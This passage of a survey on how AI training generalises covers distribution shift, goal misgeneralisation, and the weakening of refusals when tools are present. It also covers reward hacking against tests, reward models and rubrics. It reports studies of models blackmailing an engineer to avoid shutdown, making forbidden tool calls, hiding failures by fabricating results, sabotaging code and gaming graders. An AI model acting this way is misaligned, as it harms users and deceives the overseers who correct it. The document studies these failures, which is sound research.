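The paper's abstract summarises this as a performance drop with a "73% average loss", meaning that the mismatched copy lost 73% of the comparisons, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. Two equally good models would win and lose equally often, so the loss rate of 44% against a win rate of 37% indicates only a modest effect of time.

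These results are not a fair basis for concluding that lateral shift does much more harm than temporal shift, because the copies compared in the tests over time had overlapping training data. Both learned from all the prompts from the start of the collection, up to different dates, so a copy trained on batches 0 to 9 shared most of its data with one trained on batches 0 to 10. The user groups and the locations had no such overlap.

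The results may also be lopsided because the matched copy trained on prompts from the same users who supplied the test prompts. Some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, so the matched copy may have learned how to answer that template. The size of the shift is probably not the only cause, because prompts differed slightly less between user groups than over time, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups.

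The groupings also mix the two kinds of shift. Late joiners could only have written late prompts, so comparing early and late joiners partly means comparing dates. Users and places are at best stand-ins for types of task. Seegmiller and Preum did not cross the groupings, for example by following one user group over time, so their results cannot show whether the shifts interact.

### What else changes with the date

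A developer who simply plots accuracy by month will mix several causes together. Suppose the accuracies are those in the two-by-two table, and new tasks grow from 10% of requests at the old date to 40% at the new one. Overall accuracy falls from 88.8% to 79.6%, a drop of 9.2 points. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen only to 84.4%. More than half of the drop therefore comes from the change in what customers ask for. (Counting the change of mix first reduces its share to 3.6 points, which is again the effect of the interaction.)

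The mix of users can change in the same way, even within one type of task. Experienced programmers might adopt the assistant first and beginners later, and beginners' requests may leave out more of the details the assistant needs. Following the same accounts over time avoids this problem, but those users may bring harder work as they learn what the assistant can do. Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompts in which the later ones tended to be longer and to have more explicit instructions. They had picked the prompts to show this contrast, so this is only a hint.

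Difficulty is the hardest of these to rule out, since a fall in accuracy looks the same whether the model has become outdated or the tasks have become harder. *WILDS* gives the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Trained on European fields, it scored 77.1% on other European photographs and 51.2% on photographs from other continents, a drop of 25.9 points. The researchers then trained a second model, replacing some of the European images with half of the photographs from other continents. On the other half, the second model scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%. So only about 14 points of the drop clearly came from the shift. Much of the rest may reflect harder photographs, for instance of fields where the wheat grows more densely.

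Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, apply the same idea to time. They divide an older model's accuracy on later data by the accuracy of a model trained on that later data. One of their tests is to classify American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013 by gender. Around 1970, accuracy was about 99% on the training period but 77% on the years that followed. The ratio was about 90%, so a model trained on those later years would have scored about 86%. Roughly 13 points of the 22-point drop therefore came from the later photographs being harder to classify, and 9 from the age of the model.

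Their newer results on the satellite images point the other way. A model with standard training scored 31.9% on its own period and 25.7% on later ones, and kept about 75% of the accuracy of retrained models. That implies about 34% for the retrained models, so the later images were probably no harder. (The scores are lower than in *WILDS* because each model learned from a single year of images.)

### What a developer has to log

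To fill the table for a deployed language model, the developer has to run one fixed version of the model on all four groups of tasks. Scores from live use are unsuitable if they come from successive releases, because the model then changes along with the date.

Each logged request needs a timestamp and enough of its content for someone to sort it by type. The developer should sort old and new requests together, using the same definitions, because a new label for the same work could otherwise look like a new type of task. To decide which row and column each request belongs in, the developer also needs a record of which types of task the training data included, and up to what date.

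The log also needs a pseudonymous account number, the date the account first appeared and a rough location, so that the developer can compare similar users. Seegmiller and Preum could use WildChat for their study because it included timestamps, scrambled IP addresses and locations. It didn't record whether the answers were good, so they needed a model to judge them. A developer could do better by also storing test results or customers' corrections. The developer should grade all four cells by the same standard.

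Rerunning an agent's old task requires more than the logged prompt. If the developer reruns a Python task from March in September, and the program downloads the latest libraries, the task has changed. The log therefore has to include the files, software versions and tool results, as well as the system prompt and the model's settings. The system prompt and settings also help to detect infrastructure shift.

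Developers are most likely to lack the cell for new tasks at the old date. If the company deletes its March requests before anyone thinks of testing legal drafting, it cannot collect them again from its own users. It could license leases from March instead, but they may differ from what its customers would have asked for. It could also create the cell by training a small copy of the model without one type of task, such as data analysis, and testing the copy on data-analysis requests from before and after the cutoff. This gives all four cells for a task the developer already knows how to grade, but the result may not carry over to leases.

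## How good behaviour on trained tasks fails to carry over to other tasks

If the coding assistant does worse on leases from March than on Python from March, it may lack legal knowledge, which is a loss of ability. Or it may know enough law but still not do what the law firm wanted, which is a loss of intended behaviour. Teaching it more law would fix only the lack of knowledge.

### How a gap in coverage becomes a failure

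Developers train the assistant on Python because they can score it, but policies that differ only on leases get the same training reward. Usually a great many policies tie in this way. Suppose training leaves out ten kinds of task, and a policy can behave well or badly on each. For any one way of handling the Python problems, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies get exactly the same training reward, and only one of them behaves well on all ten kinds of task. This is called *underdetermination*, because the training tasks do not determine what the model does elsewhere. Training tends to find the tied policies that are easiest to learn from where the model started, rather than choosing among them at random, so the share of models that go wrong need not be 1,023 in 1,024.

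The assistant might learn to do what the customer needs or to make the checks pass. If the unit tests are thorough, both lead to the same behaviour on Python tasks. A lease has no unit tests, so an assistant that learned to pass checks may produce one that only looks complete. A goal or feature that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere is called a *proxy*. OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

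Developers can put proxies into the training data without noticing. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) points out that developers assemble post-training data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never audit the combined data. In one experiment, training examples of rejecting false claims also led a model to reject true ones. Removing those examples, or adding examples of accepting true claims, reduced the problem.

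What a model learns before post-training can also determine how it generalises when its fine-tuning data fits more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on synthetic documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, so the fine-tuning data alone cannot have determined those values.

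### The agent that ran past the coin

In the classic demonstration, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. A program generated levels with varied layouts, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

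The agent's abilities carried over because each training level had new obstacles, so it had to learn to get past obstacles in general rather than memorise a sequence of moves. But training never varied the coin's position, so heading right brought as much reward as heading for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

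A success rate can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. An agent that runs to the end will often hit the coin by accident, and the 3.63-point difference could reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Even the description "heads for the end of the level" was ambiguous. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials that got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, although they were trained together on the same levels.

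In another test, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, so this choice is a mistake only if the developer meant shape.

An agent can learn a proxy that does not perfectly match the intended goal. One game rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, including those it had no use for. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, because heading right no longer earned quite as much reward as going for the coin.

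*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) explains why greater ability may not help good behaviour carry over to new tasks. An agent might have one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions make such an agent less clumsy, but it also gets better at reaching the wrong outcome if its scores are biased.

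The CoinRun failure is passive, even though the agent was able to reach the coin. The agent never learned that the coin mattered, so it behaved as it always had and did not respond to the coin's new position. A failure can therefore be passive even when the agent has the ability to succeed.

### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Language models have a similar gap between conversation and action. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in chat, where a model can decline a harmful request with words alone. A model with tools, such as functions that search a database or send money, must also avoid calling them to carry out the request.

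Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in settings that came progressively closer to tool use. The table shows the percentage of requests that five of the models refused:

| | Plain chat | Agent-style system prompt, no tools | Tools visible, model told to reply in conversation | Model told to use the tools |
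|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 96 | 55 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 97 | 81 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 97 | 72 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 98 | 89 | 79 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94 | 94 | 87 | 78 |

The agent-style prompt had no consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered the refusal rate in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though the instructions still asked for a conversational reply. Telling the models to act brought the total drop to between 15.5 and 84.4 points.

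The models still recognised harm when they had tools, as Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from their internal activity whether a request was harmful in either case. But models with tools refused only when that signal was considerably stronger. The requests stayed the same and the models could evidently refuse them, so this looks like an active failure, in which something in the model responds to the tools and weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing. Training in which refusals and tools rarely occurred together could have caused this.

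In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and gave the model a matched version of each one, along with a set of tools. The share that led to an unsafe tool call was 10% for Command R 7B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 29% for Mistral 7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. The matched requests were also reworded to mention the tools explicitly, so this experiment alone can't show that having tools caused the change in behaviour. Rodríguez and colleagues left the original request unchanged, which makes their design stronger on that point.

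A weakened refusal signal is at best part of the explanation for the unsafe calls that Gupta and colleagues observed. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. When an unsafe call was prevented, the models usually made no call at all and rarely made a safe one.

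In February 2026, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger commercial models in fields such as finance, education and pharmaceuticals, and found the same problem. It measured the share of interactions in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. With a neutral system prompt, this share was 21% for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these cases may be less bad than they sound, because in most fields any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data was forbidden. A model that opened a record, saw what was in it and then declined to go on would count as a failure.

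Other cases are hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while passing the real social security numbers to a tool. In one run, Claude clearly knew enough to refuse, since its written reasoning identified the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it. It still tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that access controls would stop it if necessary.

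The effect of simply changing the instructions is more general evidence that the models didn't lack ability. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a warning to check whether each action was authorised, the share of GPT-5.2's interactions without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. A few sentences of warning can't have taught the model much about privacy, so they must mostly have drawn out behaviour it was already capable of. Gupta and colleagues' safety prompt likewise cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after chat refusals from 25% to 3%, though Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

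A model can look safer than it is if it makes little use of tools. Command R's 10% was the lowest rate in Gupta and colleagues' test, but it called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so part of its apparent safety is reluctance to use tools. Cartagena and Teixeira say much the same of Claude, which avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions but made no tool call in 74%. I would not draw that conclusion from those figures alone, since making no call is also the right response to a harmful request.

 

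### When safety training covers only chat

These comparisons show a gap between chat and tool use, but they don't show what the models were trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the data Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless was chat without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But in fictional tests that gave Claude 4 a goal, tools and an unethical way to succeed, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

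The model was still capable when it misbehaved, since blackmail required it to find compromising information in emails and work out how to use it. Some models even noted in their reasoning that the plan could count as blackmail before going ahead. Kutasov and colleagues think that, where safety training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In line with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

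They considered two other explanations: that the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that it had spread from training in other skills. They rejected both, mainly because further reinforcement learning and better safety data each improved behaviour in these tests. This evidence favours a coverage gap but doesn't prove it, because extra safety training could also have corrected a bad habit learned elsewhere.

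Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, describes a model that learned to cheat in the real coding environments it was trained on. The model then began to misbehave more widely, for example by attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, which a developer who tested only in chat would have missed.

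Such failures have continued in later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

### Honesty in agents

Honesty is harder to study than refusal because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents for companies that preferred not to give customers something they were owed. It first checked what each model knew, and counted a false statement as deception only if the model knew about the entitlement. When models were not told to deceive, their rates of deception varied substantially between model families and kinds of business.

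Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, separate the two kinds of loss in another way. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, so failure was often not the model's fault. The models typically concealed the failure by guessing results, switching to other sources of information or fabricating files. A broken tool explains why an agent fails at the task, but not why it hides the failure. Both studies show dishonesty in agents, but neither compares it with the same model's honesty in chat, so the evidence for a gap is weaker for honesty than for refusals.

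### When good behaviour does carry over

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, set in scenarios very like the tests, in which an assistant passed up an opportunity to misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%.

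Three million tokens of chat data with no tools matched the results of 85 million tokens of the near-copies with ethical reasoning, and the resulting model did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In these chats, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. The format and the person facing the dilemma had changed, but the conflict between a goal and a norm was the same. The quality of the answers also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests.

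In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that good behaviour can also spread between subjects. They mixed a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an ordinary reinforcement-learning run. On 44 of 53 evaluations, including some of deception and harmful agentic behaviour, the model beat a version trained with the same amount of computing. Many of these evaluations measure related things, so their results are not independent. A stricter test used only conversations about health, and behaviour still improved on evaluations unrelated to health. However, training and tests both called for traits such as honesty under pressure.

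Good behaviour doesn't always carry over to other tasks, even when they share a topic with the training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model: one trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, one trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, and one trained on neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. In chat tests, the difference between the copies trained on good and bad behaviour mostly disappeared, and in agentic tests all three scored about the same on average. Their scores on science and programming tests were also similar, so differences in ability can't have masked an effect.

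Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. They combined material on the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow with stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Their documents described the character the model was supposed to adopt, while OpenAI's were about fictional AIs. They also followed the documents with ordinary chat training, while OpenAI followed them with training on mathematics and code. Either difference could explain why only Kutasov and colleagues' results carried over to agentic tests, and no experiment has yet varied the two separately.

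## Reward signals for tasks that are hard to grade

Good behaviour only sometimes carries over to new tasks, so it is safer to train on those tasks directly. For the coding assistant, that means adding lease drafting to its reinforcement learning. The developer can easily collect requests for leases, but can't use them for reinforcement learning without a way to score the drafts. Each new kind of task needs its own reward signal, or one general enough to cover it.

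A reliable reward signal has to track what people want on unfamiliar kinds of task, and keep doing so as the model is trained to increase it. A grader can meet one condition but not the other. For example, it might rank ordinary leases correctly but give top marks to a strange document that no lawyer would write, and enough training will eventually lead the model to produce that document. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) adds that the signal must be practical to use throughout training, and argues that most methods fall short on one of these three requirements. Unit tests are easy to run and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review captures what the user wants and is hard to exploit, but it is too expensive.

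### Automatic checks

A unit test takes a program and returns pass or fail. It can't reward a feature that nobody thought to test or detect that two features fail when used together.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent submitted a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs as its compiler.

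*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove that a model cheated, since a genuine but incomplete attempt could produce the same results. The distinction matters less for training, because the visible tests reward both kinds of program as if they were finished.

Developers can fix some flaws in reward signals. The Qwen Team found that its agents sometimes looked up the original fix instead of working it out. Runs in which they retrieved it passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored the agents' steps as well as their final code. Across three coding benchmarks, the share of problems solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

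### Reward models learned from comparisons

A learned reward model scores responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. If y⁺ is the response a person chose from a pair and y⁻ the one they rejected, training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters and N is the number of pairs. If the model scores the preferred response two points higher, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum before averaging. If it scores that response two points lower, the pair adds 2.13, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order.

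The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every lease written for one client would not change it. The reward model can therefore learn which of two leases is better, but not whether either is good enough to sign. The loss also has no term for kinds of tasks that lack comparisons, so scores on those tasks depend on how the reward model generalizes from other tasks.

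A reward model's accuracy on one kind of task often carries over little to others. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model picked the answer people preferred in 70.8% of mathematics pairs but only 57.3% of coding pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A proprietary model scored 87.5% and 73.9%. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a reward model on three specialist areas and tested it on others. Its accuracy on ordinary chat was 60.98%, barely above the 59.43% of the model it started from, and on one test of creative writing it did worse than a simpler training method. Tastes also differ between users. In Zhou and Li's *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow different users' preferences, the best of 24 models reached only 49.27% accuracy.

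A more accurate reward model may not train a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a group of nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. The policies trained against them with reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

### Over-optimisation

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but training a policy against that model keeps producing new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this training affects the quality of the policy's responses. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy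 score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

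Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1, and the gain falls to zero by d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

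Quality falls only if the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation finds. Random error alone would not have this effect. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, half of every point gained would be real, and quality would keep rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. If a judge is biased towards long answers, for instance, the policy can raise its score without improving.

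The obvious precaution is to stop early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better trade-off. More comparisons also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

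Here σ is the spread in quality between responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. Experiments with those amounts of data again used a large model in place of people, and the predicted growth with √log M fitted the results well.

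The role of p shows why lateral shift is so damaging. If none of the compared responses is relevant to a lease, the developer can expect no gain on leases from the comparisons, however hard they optimise. The model overstates the problem because it assumes that the quality of each response is independent, whereas a real reward model can learn something about leases from other contracts.

### Rubrics scored by a model

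A rubric is a checklist for a particular prompt. If the prompt asks for a lease, the rubric might require the draft to name both parties, state the rent and explain how either side can end the agreement. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic test, and an expert can read and correct them.

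*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's marks with those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a passage on the right topic that never made the required point.

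Using better judges did not fix the gaps in the rubric. The three strong models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, because it is easier to list what a good answer includes than every way an answer can go wrong.

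Adding up the criteria causes a further problem, because a model can miss the one crucial decision and make up the points on several trivial criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics, and its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate, physician-written criteria for whether the answer got the main decision right for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Cutting answers by 42% made no difference, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version of this method raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the 54.1 from before training.

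Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for over-optimisation outside the training set. They trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, tested them on separate benchmarks in the same fields, and had a stronger judge grade the answers. To counter over-optimisation, they left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model could not rely on any one criterion. The table gives results for their largest model, in per cent. The last two columns are averages over the final third of training.

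| | Peak score on new benchmark | Late score on new benchmark | Late training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, about half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science, about half left out | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

A developer who watched only the training reward would have seen nearly perfect scores while the science model lost a quarter of its peak performance. Leaving out criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

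### AI-assisted human judgement

A person can also grade with a model's help. A lawyer reading a forty-page lease may miss that two clauses conflict, and a model can point this out and leave the decision to the lawyer. The person reads the response and the model's findings, then gives a verdict, which the developer can use as a reward or to train a reward model. Developers hope this lets people judge work they could not reliably judge alone.

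Using an AI assistant to help people grade depends on the assistant finding the faults that matter. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with scientists who rated hypotheses based on their own papers. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, in one case by 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale. A scientist who relied on such an assistant would rarely be told that an idea was poor. If the assistant and the policy come from similar training, they may also share blind spots.

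A reward based on evidence the grader can check is safer than one based on another model's opinion. To grade web pages, the Qwen Team had a judge click through the finished page in a live browser. This judge was harder to fool with extra code than one that only read the source.

Assistance also has to work when the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of this problem without people. A small model labelled comparisons, and a larger model learned from the labels. The larger model often did well on new examples from the same dataset but poorly on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Keeping its internal representations close to those from pretraining usually helped, but one large model trained this way scored 2.61 points below its small teacher on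 an unfamiliar dataset.

### Grading a research proposal

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write research proposals, and one task is to propose a way to keep a spam filter accurate for a year without new labelled emails.

Carrying out the proposal and measuring the filter's accuracy would be the closest equivalent to a unit test, but it could take weeks, and the reward would favour small, safe changes to existing filters. If the model also chose the test emails in its proposal, it could pick easy ones. A faster option is to predict the result. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two published ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. But the researchers who published those ideas were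 not trying to fool the forecaster, whereas a policy trained against it would learn to describe methods in whatever way makes them sound successful. Neither the benchmark nor the forecast measures whether the question was worth asking.

A rubric could require the proposal to explain how spam changes, compare the new filter with a simple alternative and stay within a budget. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted such rubrics from published papers and used a copy of the original model as the judge. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, so the reward captured something of value, but they judged its plan more feasible in only 36.4%. The judge's scores for efficient use of money and effort rose steadily, while a stronger judge's scores for the same quality fell. After about 120 training steps,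 the two judges' overall scores also began to diverge, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. In the spam-filter example, the model could add experiments to address every item in the rubric, even if they were too expensive to run.

Expert comparison avoids the checklist but is slow. Goel and colleagues allotted 45 minutes to each comparison. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, which would take 1,500 hours at that pace. Bao and colleagues had ratings from more than 5,000 scientists, enough to train a reward model that predicted experts' preferences 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality being judged. The best public reward models did so 49% to 55% of the time. Reviewers of conference papers agreed 61% of the time, though on a different task.

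Experts have biases that a model could exploit too. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and they gave more weight to a hypothesis's chance of being true than to its novelty. A model trained on their choices might learn to propose a familiar filter with a minor improvement. Reward models trained only on judgements of novelty did no better than chance at predicting judgements of feasibility, so the developer would need comparisons for each quality it cared about.

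### Is a general-purpose reward within reach?

The hopeful view is that good grading teaches habits that are useful in many fields, so developers may not need a perfect grader for every profession. Goel and colleagues trained a model on medical research plans, and it also improved by 15% on machine-learning plans, as judged by other models. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports repairing faulty rewards for medical tasks and training a model with the repaired rewards. The model's score rose by 7.4 points on a benchmark of finance tasks and by 5.6 points on legal tasks, and most of that gain came from the repairs.

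These results show that a policy can carry over what it learned to a new field, but not that a reward signal can work there. The researchers never used the medical reward to grade legal answers, and they needed separate legal rubrics to find out that the model had improved. The results also don't show that the improvement would last through further training against a legal reward.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their graders. Mahmoud and colleagues' results partly support this. In medicine, a stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale but did not eliminate it. The two views are compatible if "general-purpose" means a set of graders that developers keep repairing, rather than one they build once. It is unclear whether developers can make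 these repairs as fast as models improve. Using many graders may also teach a model to guess what each one rewards, which would be reward-seeking.

Some hard-to-grade tasks already have usable scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the rubric-trained model's writing to the untrained model's. But for open-ended scientific answers, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%, so the judges' preferences may not be a reliable measure of quality there. Large software projects lack a dependable score because tests miss how the parts interact, medical advice because a single decision can outweigh the rest of the answer, and leases because their faults can take years to show. The novelty and value of research ideas remain hard to score because experts often disagree about them.

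## Training on a broad range of tasks

A good grader for leases adds only one kind of task to the training data. Customers will also want help with grant applications, insurance claims and thousands of other tasks, and no developer can build a grader for each. Developers who train on a broad range of tasks are betting that, with enough variety, good behaviour will carry over to tasks missing from the training data.

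### Why variety helps

An environment is a type of task, along with the instructions, files and tools the model works with and the score it receives. A model can score highly in one environment by relying on features that happen to hold there. For example, the coding assistant might learn that a job is finished once the tests pass. If the company adds data analysis tasks with no tests, that shortcut no longer works, and an assistant that checks whether it has answered the question will score higher.

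Suppose that 1,000 shortcuts work in the first environment, and that each has a 50% chance of working in any new one. After five more environments, about 31 shortcuts will have worked in all of them, and after ten, about one. This assumes that a shortcut's chance of working in one new environment doesn't depend on whether it works in the others. Ten more Python suites from the same supplier may all use the same style of instructions and the same test program, and if they do, most of the shortcuts will still work.

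Adding training environments can't rule out a shortcut that works in all of them. For example, an assistant that does whatever it expects the grader to score highly will earn full reward in every environment. The main argument against broad training starts from this limitation.

### More examples or more environments

A developer can collect more examples from an existing environment, build new environments, or make the training tasks more like deployment tasks. These approaches are easy to confuse because all three make the training set bigger.

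More examples of the same kind soon stop helping. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems. Its scores levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set brought little benefit over the smaller one.

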